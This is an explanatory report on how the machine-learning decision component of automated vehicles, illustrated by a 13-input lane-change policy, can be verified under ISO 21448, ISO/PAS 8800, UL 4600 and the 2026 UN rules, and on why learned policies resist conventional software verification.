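# Verifying the machine-learning decision component of automated vehicles: robustness testing, randomized input testing and the open research gaps

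## What is the decision component of an automated vehicle, and what would verifying it mean?

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle in which a computer system does the driving for some or all of a trip. The decision component is the part of that system that decides what the vehicle does next, such as keeping its lane, changing lane, yielding or stopping. Standards also call it the decision algorithm or planning algorithm. It takes a description of the traffic situation or, in newer designs, raw sensor data, and produces a manoeuvre or a trajectory (a planned path with timing). Engineers used to write the decision component by hand as a set of rules. Many now train it from data to produce a policy, which is a learned function that maps each observed situation to a driving action.

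How much a vehicle relies on its decision component depends on its level of automation. The engineering association SAE International grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. Up to Level 2, a human driver supervises at all times. At Level 3, the system does all the driving under set conditions while a person stands ready to take over, and at Level 4 nobody needs to stand ready. *Safety First for Automated Driving* (Wood, Robbel and colleagues, 2019), a guide from eleven car makers, suppliers and technology companies, explains that up to Level 2 assessors can concentrate on actuators, electronics and a few worst-case scenarios, because the driver is responsible for the rest. From Level 3 upwards, they have to assess the driving itself, across far more scenarios.

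### From sensors to actuators

In Wood and colleagues' generic architecture, cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) observe the surroundings. Sensor fusion merges their measurements into a list of objects with attributes such as position and speed. A prediction step estimates what each road user will do next. The decision component, which they call drive planning, combines the object list and predictions with the traffic rules and the vehicle's own position and motion to produce a trajectory. Motion control converts the trajectory into commands for steering, brakes and powertrain. As the vehicle moves, other drivers respond, and the sensors measure the new situation.

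The decision component therefore relies on assumptions made in the prediction step before it. A planner that always prepared for the worst conceivable behaviour of everyone nearby would create new risks by braking and swerving, so Wood and colleagues want prediction to work with worst-case *reasonable* behaviour. They also concede that safe driving always depends on assumptions about other people, such as how hard the car in front can brake. Anyone who verifies a driving decision has to say which of these assumptions the result depends on.

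The boundary between deciding and controlling can differ from one system to another. In *Automated Lane Change Decision Making using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the learned part only chooses whether to stay in the lane, move left or move right. A conventional controller then steers the vehicle into the chosen lane.

### A lane-change policy as the example

A policy of that small kind will serve as the example from here on. It drives on a motorway and has 13 input numbers: the vehicle's own speed, plus the gap and the relative speed for each of six surrounding vehicles, namely the nearest one ahead and the nearest one behind in its own lane, in the lane to the left and in the lane to the right. Written out, the input is

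x = (v, d₁, Δv₁, d₂, Δv₂, …, d₆, Δv₆),

where v is the own speed, d a gap and Δv a relative speed. The policy π is a neural network, and π(x) is one of three outputs: keep lane, move left, move right. The size is realistic for research. Mirchevska, Pek and colleagues (2018), in *High-level decision making for safe and reasonable autonomous lane changing*, trained a lane-change policy on 13 continuous features in simulated motorway traffic, and they added a formal safety check so that only safe actions reached the vehicle. The example here is the bare network, before any such check corrects it.

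The example policy's thirteen numbers leave out a lot, including the vehicles two lanes away and an explicit signal for whether a lane to the right exists. The policy in *Automated Lane Change Decision Making using Deep Reinforcement Learning* receives both. If a car two lanes to the left is about to move into the gap the example policy has picked, the thirteen numbers are the same as they would be without that car, so the policy makes the same decision.

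### Hand-written, learned and end-to-end planners

A hand-written planner for this task would consist of rules such as "move left if the vehicle ahead is slower than the desired speed and the gap on the left exceeds a set number of metres". An engineer can trace a decision made by such rules back to a line of code and from there to a requirement. In *A Reinforcement Learning Based Approach for Automated Lane Change Maneuvers*, Wang, Chan and de La Fortelle (2018) give the usual objection that these rules may perform well under the conditions their designers had in mind but fail when something unexpected happens.

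Learned planners that receive a list of objects replace the rules and leave the rest of the chain unchanged. The example policy is one such planner, as is the policy in *Deep Surrogate Q-Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2020), whose input includes the relative distance, speed and lane of every vehicle within sensor range.

End-to-end models use a single network to turn camera images into a trajectory. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) describes a small open model with 68 million parameters. Its inputs are the current front-camera image, another from one second earlier, the vehicle's own speed and, optionally, points 40, 60 and 80 metres ahead on the intended route. The network receives no object list, so it has to extract any information about other vehicles from the pixels.

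Vision-language-action models are the newest variety. They add a part that produces driving actions to a large model trained on both images and text. Alpamayo 2 Super, which NVIDIA released in August 2026, has 34 billion parameters, with 32 billion in the reasoning part and 2 billion in the part that generates the trajectory. It takes input from up to seven cameras. Besides a trajectory, it can return a written explanation of a decision and a high-level label such as "yield" or "change lanes". The example policy's only output corresponds to this label.

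### Imitation learning and reinforcement learning

In imitation learning, engineers collect recordings of human driving and adjust the network until its output is close to what the human did in each recorded situation. KE:SAI used about 1,800 hours of public recordings and describes two known weaknesses of the method that matter for testing. The first is that most recorded driving is uneventful, so a network can predict the next speed quite well by copying the present one. A policy that has learned this shortcut, called the copycat problem, brakes too late when the car ahead slows down. The second weakness appears at a fork, where some drivers go left and some go right. A network that minimises its average error may choose the mean of the two paths, which runs between the lanes. To counter these problems, KE:SAI withheld the speed and the route points during early training and used a planner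 that can commit to one of several possible paths.

Reinforcement learning needs no human examples. The policy acts, usually in a simulator, receives a numerical reward after each step, and changes to collect more reward over time. *Dynamic Interaction-Aware Scene Understanding for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2019) gives a reward that would suit the example policy: 1 − |v − v_desired| / v_desired − p, where p is a small penalty for changing lane. If the desired speed is 120 km/h and a lorry ahead holds the vehicle to 90 km/h, each step behind the lorry earns 1 − 30/120 = 0.75. With a penalty of 0.01, the value in *Deep Surrogate Q-Learning for Autonomous Driving*, a step in which the policy changes lane earns 0.74, but every later step at full speed earns 1, so overtaking earns more reward over time. The formula has no term for collisions. In both papers, a separate, fixed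 safety module checks distances and keeps the vehicle in its lane if the network picks an unsafe lane change. Training therefore does little to teach the network to avoid dangerous gaps, so a tester should know whether the object under test includes the module.

### What is on the road in 2025 and 2026

Waymo's driverless taxi service is the best-documented deployed system. According to Waymo's post *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), its vehicles use a compressed version of a large model whose parts are trained together, with the error signal passing from the trajectory back to the sensor inputs. Waymo used to rely on recordings of manual driving. It now uses mostly data from its own driverless vehicles and trains the policy further by reinforcement learning in simulation. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* concluded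 from that post that Waymo's commercial fleet, like Tesla's, runs on a model trained end to end.

"End to end" can mean two things. Waymo's model is trained end to end but still produces explicit objects and road elements as intermediate outputs. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) defines a *pure* end-to-end model as one that goes from raw pixels to steering commands with no intermediate outputs to inspect. Waymo rejects that design, and it runs a separate validation layer in the vehicle that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. Waymo (2026) considers vision-language models too slow for real-time control and too weak in spatial awareness, so in its system they only supply hints to a faster component. Waymo has an obvious interest in contrasting its design with its competitors'. In Axios' *Waymo says there's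 no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), its head of onboard software warned of the risks in their growing reliance on single end-to-end systems.

NVIDIA plans a similar arrangement for cars. 日経ビジネス電子版 Special's *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026), a sponsored report on a Japanese industry summit, describes a version of Alpamayo with roughly 2 billion parameters for use on board. A conventional planner and the learned one each propose a trajectory, and an arbitration layer chooses between them. Both companies' designs therefore put another component between the large learned model and the vehicle's controls. The small object-list policies remain mostly a research tool, but they are a lenient test case for verification, because a model that takes input from seven cameras will be no easier to verify than a policy with thirteen inputs and three outputs.

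### Where the line between perception and decision disappears

When perception passes the decision component a list of objects, a tester can write that list by hand. For example, the tester can enter a car 20 metres behind in the left lane, closing at 10 metres per second, and see what the example policy does. For this reason, Wood and colleagues consider the complexity of testing a planner manageable with synthetic inputs alone. Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2018), in *Open Problems in Engineering and Quality Assurance*, go further and argue that each subsystem needs its own quality assurance, because the methods that suit an image-recognition network do not carry over to a network that learned to plan through reinforcement learning.

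A tester cannot do this with an end-to-end model. Its image-processing layers pass hundreds or thousands of numbers to its planning layers, and these numbers have no agreed meaning, so nobody can type "20 metres behind" into them. The tester has to produce camera images of the situation instead. If the model then makes a bad lane change, the tester cannot tell from the images alone whether it failed to detect the car or detected it and misjudged the gap. Wood and colleagues write that machine-learned subsystems "cannot be decomposed and need to be tested as a whole", which increases the testing effort.

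Developers have partial remedies. KE:SAI's network can also output the objects around it, and NVIDIA presents Alpamayo's written reasons as a way to tell whether a failure began in perception, reasoning or the choice of action. Both are additional outputs. KE:SAI's planner reads 64 internal feature vectors from the image encoder, and the objects are decoded separately from the same encoder. A correct object list is therefore evidence that the planner had access to the information, but weaker evidence that it used it. Waymo's explicit objects are more useful because software can check a proposed trajectory against them. But if the check uses objects from the same encoder as the planner, it will also miss any car the encoder missed.

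### Verification, validation and the operational design domain

Verification means showing that a component meets its stated requirements, while validation means showing that the whole vehicle is acceptably safe in its intended use. Wood and colleagues illustrate verification with the electronic accelerator, where the requirement is that the wheels never receive unrequested drive torque. Engineers can test the redundant pedal sensors and processors that prevent it. Validation comes afterwards and involves building a statistical argument over both scenarios the developers foresaw and those they did not. Usage varies across the field, and Kuwajima and colleagues count validation as part of verification.

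For the lane-change policy, one requirement could read: *the policy must not choose a lane change if the nearest vehicle behind in the target lane would then have to brake hard to avoid a collision.* A tester can check this from two of the thirteen inputs. If the rear vehicle closes at speed Δv across a gap d and its driver reacts at once, it needs a constant deceleration of Δv²/(2d). At a closing speed of 10 m/s, a 30-metre gap requires gentle braking of 1.7 m/s², while a 10-metre gap requires 5 m/s², which most people would consider hard braking. Someone still has to set the limit for hard braking, and writing requirements that are both precise and complete is difficult.

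Even if the policy satisfied this requirement for every possible input, the vehicle could still be unsafe because the thirteen numbers don't include the car two lanes over. Verifying the component would not reveal that gap, but validating the vehicle might.

Both kinds of claim hold only within an operational design domain (ODD): the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the system is meant to drive. Kuwajima and colleagues compare it to the scope of a warranty. In the example, the ODD might be motorways with separated carriageways, at 60 to 130 km/h, without snow or ice. That sets the range of the own-speed input. There is no input for weather, although a wet road lengthens every braking distance. The vehicle also has to detect whether it is inside its ODD. Wood and colleagues regard an error in this as safety-related only if the system registers "inside" when the vehicle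 is outside. The opposite error only makes the system safely switch the automation off.

### Open-loop and closed-loop testing

In open-loop testing, the tester compares the component's decisions with a recording, and those decisions have no effect on what happens next. NVIDIA tested Alpamayo this way on 1,434 difficult recorded samples. The best of its six predicted paths for each sample lay an average of 0.91 metres from the path actually driven over 6.4 seconds. Waymo also uses the term for replays in which the automated vehicle moves freely but the surrounding traffic follows its recorded course. NVIDIA illustrates the flaw with a lane change in which the automated vehicle moves over and the car beside it continues on its recorded path without reacting.

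In closed-loop testing, the simulator executes each decision, computes the new situation and passes it back to the policy. If the simulator also models how other drivers react, a car behind can brake in response to the vehicle's actions. NVIDIA tested Alpamayo this way in 913 reconstructed scenes and found collisions and near misses that the open-loop scores had not shown. How far simulated results carry over to real roads is a separate problem.

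The choice between the two depends on the requirement. The rear-vehicle requirement concerns a single decision, so a tester can feed in thirteen numbers and compare the answer with the rule, without a simulator. A requirement that the vehicle must not weave back and forth between two lanes concerns a sequence of decisions, each of which changes the next input, so only a closed loop can test it.

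## Which verification methods do standards and regulators recommend for it?

The rear-vehicle requirement in the lane-change example defines which lane changes are unacceptable, but not how many gaps and speeds to try, whether to test the network alone or in the car, or how many wrong decisions are too many. Most of the published advice on these points comes from ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, whose standards are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them. Only the normative passages of a standard bind a company that claims to comply, while the informative passages give advice and examples. None of the standards and regulations covered here sets a maximum acceptable failure rate for a learned decision component.

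### Hazards in a system that works as designed

The car industry's older safety standard, ISO 26262, deals with electrical and electronic systems that malfunction, for example because a chip fails or a programmer makes a mistake. The lane-change policy can cause a crash without any malfunction, if the processor correctly computes the function that training produced but that function picks a dangerous gap. ISO addressed this problem in *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO/PAS 21448, 2019). A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a preliminary form of standard. The full standard, ISO 21448, replaced it in June 2022.

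ISO (2022) defines the safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF, as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by functional insufficiencies. An insufficiency can lie in the system's specification or its performance, and it leads to hazardous behaviour only when a specific feature of a scenario, called a triggering condition, activates it. The example policy has no input for the car two lanes to the left, which is an insufficiency of specification. The triggering condition is that this car moves towards the same gap at the same moment, and the hazardous behaviour is a lane change into that gap. If the policy had all the inputs it needed but had learned to misjudge fast-approaching cars, the defect would be a performance insufficiency.

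ISO lists unexpected behaviour of decision-making algorithms and a lack of robustness to variations in sensor input among the possible causes of such hazards, and it considers these causes particularly relevant to machine learning. It concedes that an insufficiency could count as a systematic fault, a category that ISO 26262 already covers. But ISO 26262 deals with deviations from the intended functionality and assumes that this functionality is safe, which a tester needs to check for a learned policy.

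### Known and unknown scenarios

SOTIF work sorts scenarios by whether the developers know of them and whether the system behaves hazardously in them. For the lane-change policy, the four combinations could look like this:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A slow lorry ahead and an empty left lane; the policy overtakes | A car closing fast in the left lane; in simulation, the policy pulled out in front of it |
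| Unknown | A combination of gaps and speeds that nobody has tried and the policy handles well | A combination that nobody has tried and in which the policy would cut in |

Becker, Brewer and Yount (2020), in *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers*, applied the process to a similar system, a generic Level 3 "highway chauffeur", without simulation or testing. They wrote the report for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, but it does not necessarily represent NHTSA's opinion. They identified four vehicle-level hazards, including a lane change into an occupied space. They then listed 59 potential triggering events that stem from the limits of sensors, algorithms and other parts, 22 that stem from foreseeable misuse, and 126 example countermeasures. One countermeasure is to abort the lane change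 and return to the original lane when confidence in the planned path falls too low. Another is to hand control to the driver when the actual path departs from the planned one by more than "TBD percent", a threshold still to be determined.

The industry experts whom Becker and colleagues interviewed identify known hazardous scenarios through structured analysis, accident data and experience with earlier systems. Once developers have added a countermeasure and shown that it works, they count the scenario as known and not hazardous. To find unknown hazardous scenarios, they combine analysis with road tests, track tests and simulation. A road test may reveal a new type of situation by chance, and engineers then simulate many variations of it. The experts agreed that developers are unlikely to find all of these scenarios. Those that remain contribute to the system's residual risk. Developers do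 not search for unknown scenarios that the system handles safely.

This division roughly matches the distinction between verification and validation in ISO's 2019 document, where verification mainly addresses known hazardous scenarios and validation mainly addresses unknown ones.

### Tests for known hazardous scenarios

ISO/PAS 21448 suggests tests for each part of the system. Becker and colleagues collected those for known hazardous scenarios in a table of thirteen tests and noted the parts to which each applies. Seven of them matter most for a decision component:

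| Test | What the tester does | Where Becker and colleagues place it |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements-based test | Derives test cases from each written requirement and compares the outcome with it | Sensors, algorithm, actuators, integrated system |
| Injection of triggering inputs | Feeds in inputs that may provoke unintended behaviour | Sensors, algorithm |
| In-the-loop test | Connects a model, the software or the hardware to a simulation and runs selected scenarios | Sensors, algorithm, actuators, integrated system |
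| Robustness to interference | Adds disturbances from other sources and checks the output | Algorithm |
| Noise injection | Makes the signal weaker relative to the noise and checks the behaviour | Integrated system |
| Randomized input test | Draws inputs at random instead of choosing each by hand | Integrated system |
| Architectural analysis | Examines properties of the design, such as the independence of its parts | Algorithm |

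The other six methods are vehicle tests in selected scenarios, controllability tests, tests in different environmental conditions, and separate checks on component characteristics, sensor mounting and ageing. The vehicle tests in selected scenarios also apply to the algorithm.

For the lane-change policy, a requirements-based test could present a car 10 metres behind in the left lane, closing at 10 m/s, and fail the policy if it moves left. To inject a triggering input, the tester must first suspect a weakness. If the sensors sometimes lose a motorcycle for half a second, for example, the tester removes the motorcycle from the object list for that long and checks whether the policy pulls out. Architectural analysis needs no driving. If a separate safety module can veto the policy's lane changes, the analyst checks whether the module gets its distances from the same object list as the policy.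 If it does, the two are not independent.

Becker and colleagues assign randomized input tests only to the integrated system, which is surprising because a tester can feed random values for the thirteen inputs straight into the policy. They do not explain why. One plausible reason is that random values may describe traffic that cannot occur, whereas a complete system in a simulated world receives inputs that are at least consistent with each other. Another is that a mistake by the policy may never affect the vehicle's driving if another component blocks it. They also list noise injection only under the integrated system, even though they list the closely related test for interference only under the algorithm. Elsewhere in the report, they suggest simulations with simulated noise and random inputs drawn from the whole range of values possible within the operational design domain, so the placement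 should not be read as a restriction.

They also warn that a system can reach the correct outcome by chance. In their example, a road has stray markings, and the system follows the right ones despite having little confidence in them. A good test should distinguish this from a case where the system detected the markings properly. The lane-change policy poses the same problem, because it returns "keep lane" both when it has registered the approaching car and when it would have stayed in its lane anyway. For tests that vary a known scenario, the report cites the safety researchers Philip Koopman and Michael Wagner, who favour variations that make the scenario harder over variations clustered around the normal case.

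### Tests for unknown scenarios, and when to stop

The lists for known and unknown hazardous scenarios both include randomized input tests, noise injection and architectural analysis. The list for unknown scenarios also includes in-the-loop tests on randomized cases, long-term vehicle tests, fleet tests, corner cases, worst-case analysis and comparison with existing systems. Becker and colleagues note that developers typically apply these additional methods to the integrated system, in simulation and in vehicles.

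ISO/PAS 21448 only recommended that engineers determine how long such testing should last and justify that length, which the interviewed experts generally regarded as a gap. One of its annexes describes a target number of miles without a new unknown hazardous scenario. The count may have to restart whenever engineers change the design, since a fix can introduce a new hazard. Becker and colleagues also distinguish testing that looks for new hazards from testing meant to demonstrate safety. If a demonstration keeps revealing new hazardous scenarios, the earlier search was inadequate or something else in the validation is wrong.

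Crash statistics are one possible benchmark. Becker and colleagues cite 43 lane-change crashes per billion miles for light vehicles on US highways and suggest that an automated system should do no worse. They caution that the comparison may be unreliable because "highway" in the statistics may not match the system's operational design domain, minor crashes often go unreported, and the data record rain but not its intensity. The experts suggested comparing the system with a human driver in the same situation, on the assumption that one cannot reasonably expect it to avoid a crash that a human could not. Neither benchmark provides a pass criterion for the policy itself, because a crash rate depends on the whole vehicle and the traffic around it.

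### From the 2019 specification to the 2022 standard

ISO wrote the 2019 document mainly for Levels 1 and 2. Developers could consider it for higher levels, but ISO warned that they might need additional measures. Only its eight statements of objectives are normative, and the rest, including the tests, is informative. A company can claim compliance by listing the objectives and arguing that it has achieved them.

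The 2022 edition covers Levels 1 to 5 and adds a clause requiring the manufacturer to monitor the system in the field after release. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes the 2019 clause on decision algorithms as an approach to verifying them. In the 2022 edition, that clause became clause 10.4, "Planning algorithm verification". The table of contents of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) lists it on page 47 and the next clause on page 48, so it takes up about one page of a 181-page document.

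More of the relevant guidance is in the informative annexes. Annex D.2 deals with machine learning. The table of contents of the draft *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021) also lists guidance on choosing scenario parameters, on sampling, and on specifying a "driving policy". ISO uses this term differently from machine-learning researchers, to mean the strategy and rules that define acceptable vehicle actions. A driving policy in this sense is closer to the rear-vehicle requirement than to the network that has to satisfy it.

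Developers still choose which tests to use. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains that they must show their methods are suitable for demonstrating compliance with the acceptance criteria. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) finds that the SOTIF standard's normative part has few "shall" requirements compared with ISO 26262, aerospace standards and UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products. The SOTIF standard calls for scenario-based testing, but *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) points out that ISO specifies neither techniques for generating scenarios nor metrics for deciding whether a set of them is sufficient. Two companies could therefore both follow the standard and test the same lane-change policy on very different sets of traffic situations.

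*Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) illustrates this freedom. It applies ISO 21448 to a conventional trajectory planner based on model predictive control, which repeatedly computes the best trajectory over a short period ahead. ISO has one list of general analysis methods and another specifically for planning algorithms. The researchers selected the methods they thought appropriate and pursued only some of those.

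For the final judgement, ISO uses an acceptance criterion, which represents the absence of an unreasonable level of risk, and a validation target, which is a value that supports the claim that the system meets the criterion. ISO's examples are "one accident per X km" as a reasonable level of risk and no hazardous behaviour during "a Y hour endurance run", and the developer has to supply X and Y. Leaving these values open is understandable for a standard that covers everything from emergency braking to driverless taxis, but it means that an outsider can learn little about how safe a particular policy is from a statement of compliance with ISO 21448.

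ISO's catalogue lists the standard as due for revision. The Dutch research organisation TNO (2025) considers both ISO 21448 and UL 4600 insufficient for data-driven AI. It names four difficulties: describing the operational design domain mathematically, specifying correct behaviour in every situation, interpreting the models, and quantifying risk from a finite number of tests. The first largely does not apply to the lane-change policy, because its input is only thirteen numbers, but the other three do.

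### ISO/PAS 8800 and its requirements for AI components

In December 2024, ISO published *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800), which adapts and extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for the AI parts of a vehicle, whatever the AI method or vehicle function. ISO explains that applications vary too widely and the technology changes too quickly for it to provide detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk. The document concentrates on principles for building a safety argument for each project.

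Clause 12 of ISO/PAS 8800 covers verification and validation. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a guide for the British standards body BSI, sets out the clause's main requirements. Developers have to produce evidence that the AI system meets its safety requirements and evidence that gives confidence it has no unintended functionality. They have to test the integrated system and every AI component that can be tested on its own. Each test case for a component needs pass/fail criteria, and the test cases together have to verify the safety requirements "adequately" within the specified input space.

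The requirement to test components on their own applies to the lane-change policy, which can run without the rest of the car. A company that claims to comply therefore has to test the policy separately, regardless of what the 2019 tables listed under the integrated system. But ISO leaves the pass/fail criteria to the developer, who also has to argue that the coverage is adequate.

Clause 12 refers to ISO 26262's part on ordinary software for methods of deriving test cases: analysing the requirements, dividing inputs into classes that should behave alike, testing at the boundaries between classes, and guessing where errors are likely. For example, if the developer defines hard braking in the rear-vehicle requirement as anything above 3 m/s², the formula Δv²/(2d) reaches this limit at a gap of 16.7 metres when the closing speed is 10 m/s. A boundary test then tries 16 metres, where the policy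 must not move over, and 17 metres, where it may. Correct answers on both sides of the boundary are good evidence that a hand-written rule is correct for the rest of each class, but they are weaker evidence for a neural network, because nothing guarantees that the network changes its answer only at that boundary.

Hawkins works through an official example of the process for a network that detects stop signs. The example starts from a permissible number of missed signs per 1,000 miles and uses assumptions about camera frame rate and braking distance to derive requirements for the network. The network must correctly detect a stop sign on the vehicle's path in 95% of the frames in which one exists within 80 metres, and place it within 1.2 metres of its true position. Where there is no sign, the network "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". This requirement is ambiguous.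 It presumably means that the network must report no sign in more than 99% of such frames, but one could also read it as allowing false detections in up to 99% of them.

Hawkins then translates these requirements into a score computed on test images. The score is mean average precision, which combines missed signs, false detections and inaccurate positions. The network has to score at least 0.90 across specified ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. People who took no part in development assemble the verification images and include difficult combinations, such as fog with a partly hidden sign in low light. The selected network meets the 0.90 threshold until artificial haze reaches 0.5 on the test tool's scale. The stated aim was to match a competent human driver in fog, but Hawkins gives no measurement of human drivers for comparison.

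All these numbers come from the example. ISO prescribes none of them, and they would not apply to the lane-change policy. A person can label an image "stop sign". The vehicle also sees the same sign in many frames, so Hawkins's decision component can wait for more evidence before it acts, whereas a single wrong "move left" can start a dangerous manoeuvre. A developer of the policy could use the same reasoning to get from a tolerable rate of harm at vehicle level to a measurable requirement on the network. The hard part would be working out how often the policy may choose a bad gap, which depends on how often other drivers brake in time.

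### The safety case and related standards

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. ISO/PAS 8800 uses the term "assurance argument" for much the same thing. For the lane-change policy, the main claim might be that on motorways, at 60 to 130 km/h, it does not choose lane changes that force the car behind to brake hard. Supporting claims would cover the requirement, the training data, the tests and the consequences of a wrong decision, each with its own evidence. A reviewer can then challenge a particular step. For example, a test report that contains no gaps shorter than 20 metres cannot support a claim about short gaps.

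*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents such a case in full for the machine-learning component of a pedestrian emergency braking system. It follows the SOTIF process iteratively. The developers specify requirements, analyse the risks and look for triggering conditions. If the system's response to these is unacceptable, they modify the function and update the requirements. Otherwise they verify the system in known hazardous scenarios, then use validation tests to estimate how likely it is to meet unknown ones. Like BSI's stop-sign detector, the component recognises objects but does not plan manoeuvres.

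UL 4600's central requirement is a safety case. It lists topics the case must address and calls for independent assessment, but it prescribes no test method and sets no pass mark for performance. NHTSA's *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) listed UL 4600, functional safety and SOTIF as process measures for reducing risk. It was an early notice inviting comments on possible rules, and it made none of the three mandatory.

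ISO/TS 5083, a 2025 technical specification, covers the design, verification and validation of whole automated driving systems. ISO describes its Annex B as an application of ISO/PAS 8800 to such systems, which makes the annex the closest link between the general AI guidance and a driving policy. ISO also refers developers to ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, a technical report that surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. A second part, ISO/IEC 24029-2, covers formal methods, which use mathematical proof, in more detail. Both parts apply to neural networks in any industry, so a tester can use them to choose a method but not to decide how much disturbance a lane-change policy has to tolerate.

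### The UN rules adopted in June 2026

Governments set binding requirements for vehicles, and many base them on rules negotiated at the United Nations. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane-keeping systems, is in force. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* notes that the regulation requires scenario-based testing, as the SOTIF standard does. In June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two broader texts on automated driving systems, a UN Regulation and a global technical regulation.

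Both texts require the manufacturer to operate a safety management system (documented processes and responsibilities for safety from design until the vehicle leaves service). The manufacturer must also present a safety case, show that its test environments, including any simulator, are credible, monitor vehicles in use, and report safety problems. For the lane-change policy, monitoring could reveal that drivers behind have to brake harder than the simulations predicted, which the manufacturer would then have to address.

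The rules cover the automated driving system as a whole and let the manufacturer choose how to test a neural network inside it, which metrics to use and how to divide the tolerable risk among components. Neither text sets a required number of randomized tests or a permitted rate of bad lane changes. A manufacturer can use ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 to organise its evidence, but the authorities must still judge whether that evidence supports the safety case.

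The two texts differ in legal status because they rest on different treaties. Under a 1958 agreement, countries approve vehicle types before sale and recognise one another's approvals. The parties have six months from notification to object to a new UN Regulation, which then enters into force unless more than a fifth of them have objected. In early October 2026 that period was still running, so the new Regulation was not yet binding. Even after it enters into force, each party decides whether to apply it.

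The global technical regulation falls under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States and China. It does not bind manufacturers directly. A country that voted for it must put it through its own rule-making process, which may produce a different rule or none. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so even a national version of the rule would not by itself mean that an official examines the safety case before the car goes on sale.

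## Why can a learned driving decision not be checked like ordinary software?

Verification of ordinary software relies on written requirements, a design that engineers can split into parts, code that people can read, and a product that stays the same after testing. Part 6 of ISO 26262, which covers software, relies on all four. Engineers break each safety requirement down into requirements for smaller and smaller units of code, then check each unit against its own requirement. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) examines how much of Part 6 still works when a component learns from examples.

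They found two main obstacles: nobody can fully specify what the component should do, and nobody can interpret the trained result. To estimate the effect of each obstacle, they judged which of the standard's methods remain usable under it. They gave methods that ISO highly recommends twice the weight of those it recommends, and averaged the scores over the standard's four risk levels. In the table, "verification" mainly means reviewing and analyzing a design or its code, a narrower meaning than elsewhere.

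| Situation | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the implementation | 50% | 52% |
| A specification exists, but people cannot interpret the implementation | 26% | 97% |

A neural network trained without a specification has both problems, and Salay and Czarnecki give no score for that combination. But a usable method must work despite both, so the share of usable methods cannot exceed the lower figure in each column, which is 26% for verification and 52% for testing. These shares of methods rest on two researchers' judgement and do not measure how many defects the remaining methods would find.

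### Requirements that nobody wrote down

Salay and Czarnecki's main example is pedestrian detection. An engineer can define a pedestrian as a standing figure with a head, a torso, two arms and two legs, but this rule leaves out a person in a wheelchair. Developers therefore train a network on examples. These cannot replace the missing requirement, which would cover every input that fits its description, possibly infinitely many. A training set is limited to the cases it contains, and often few of them are the rare, dangerous ones. Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, call the training data the "de facto requirements" of a learned system. They add that two situations that look almost the same to a person may differ more for the network.

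The lane-change policy learns by reinforcement, so there is no set of correct answers to check it against. In practice, the reward serves as its requirement, and the reward formula given earlier has no term for collisions.

The pedestrian argument may not fully apply to driving decisions. In *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles*, Marko, Möhlmann and colleagues (2020) see a fundamental difference between perception and control. They think the desired properties of a learned controller, unlike those of a perception module, can usually be stated precisely in mathematical terms. The rear-vehicle requirement supports this view, since it needs only a gap, a closing speed and a limit. But it only rules out certain lane changes. It does not specify when the policy should overtake, how long it may stay behind a lorry, or what it should do when another driver wants the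 same gap.

Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado (*From Operational Design Domain to Action*, 2026) point out that an operational design domain describes where a vehicle may drive but not what it must be able to do there. They list 21 behaviours that a vehicle should master, each subject to conflicting demands of safety, compliance, comfort and efficiency. Their entry for a motorway lane change requires a minimum time to collision and a minimum time gap in the target lane, plus a maximum sideways acceleration. The limits are symbols without values, and the gap limits become stricter in rain, fog or darkness. They offer the list as an illustration, not as a complete specification of any product, but it shows that a lane change involves much more than the single rear-vehicle rule.

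Salay and Czarnecki propose that developers should program any safety requirement they can specify completely and use machine learning only for the rest. This is sensible, but it means that the learned part is the part nobody knew how to specify completely. For that part, they ask developers to write the strongest partial specification they can, in the form "for every input that meets condition A, the output must meet condition B". In the lane-change example, A could be "the car behind on the left would have to brake at more than 3 m/s²" and B "the output is not *move left*". The policy may still keep its lane or move right.

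Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, suggest treating the test data as the requirement. The customer and developer would agree on the mix of conditions, for example 40% fine days, 30% fine nights, 20% rainy days and 10% rainy nights, and on the required accuracy in each. This makes the assumed operating conditions explicit, but somebody must still know the right answer in every test case, which is easy when labelling a picture of a pedestrian and hard when judging a lane change.

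Kuwajima and colleagues also checked how well SQuARE, an ISO/IEC family of standards for software quality, applies to machine learning. SQuARE contains 366 basic quantities that engineers measure or count. They compared each with four properties of learned models: no requirements specification, no design specification, low robustness and low transparency. They found a problem in only 20 of the 1,464 combinations. Eight of these involve missing requirements and seven involve low robustness.

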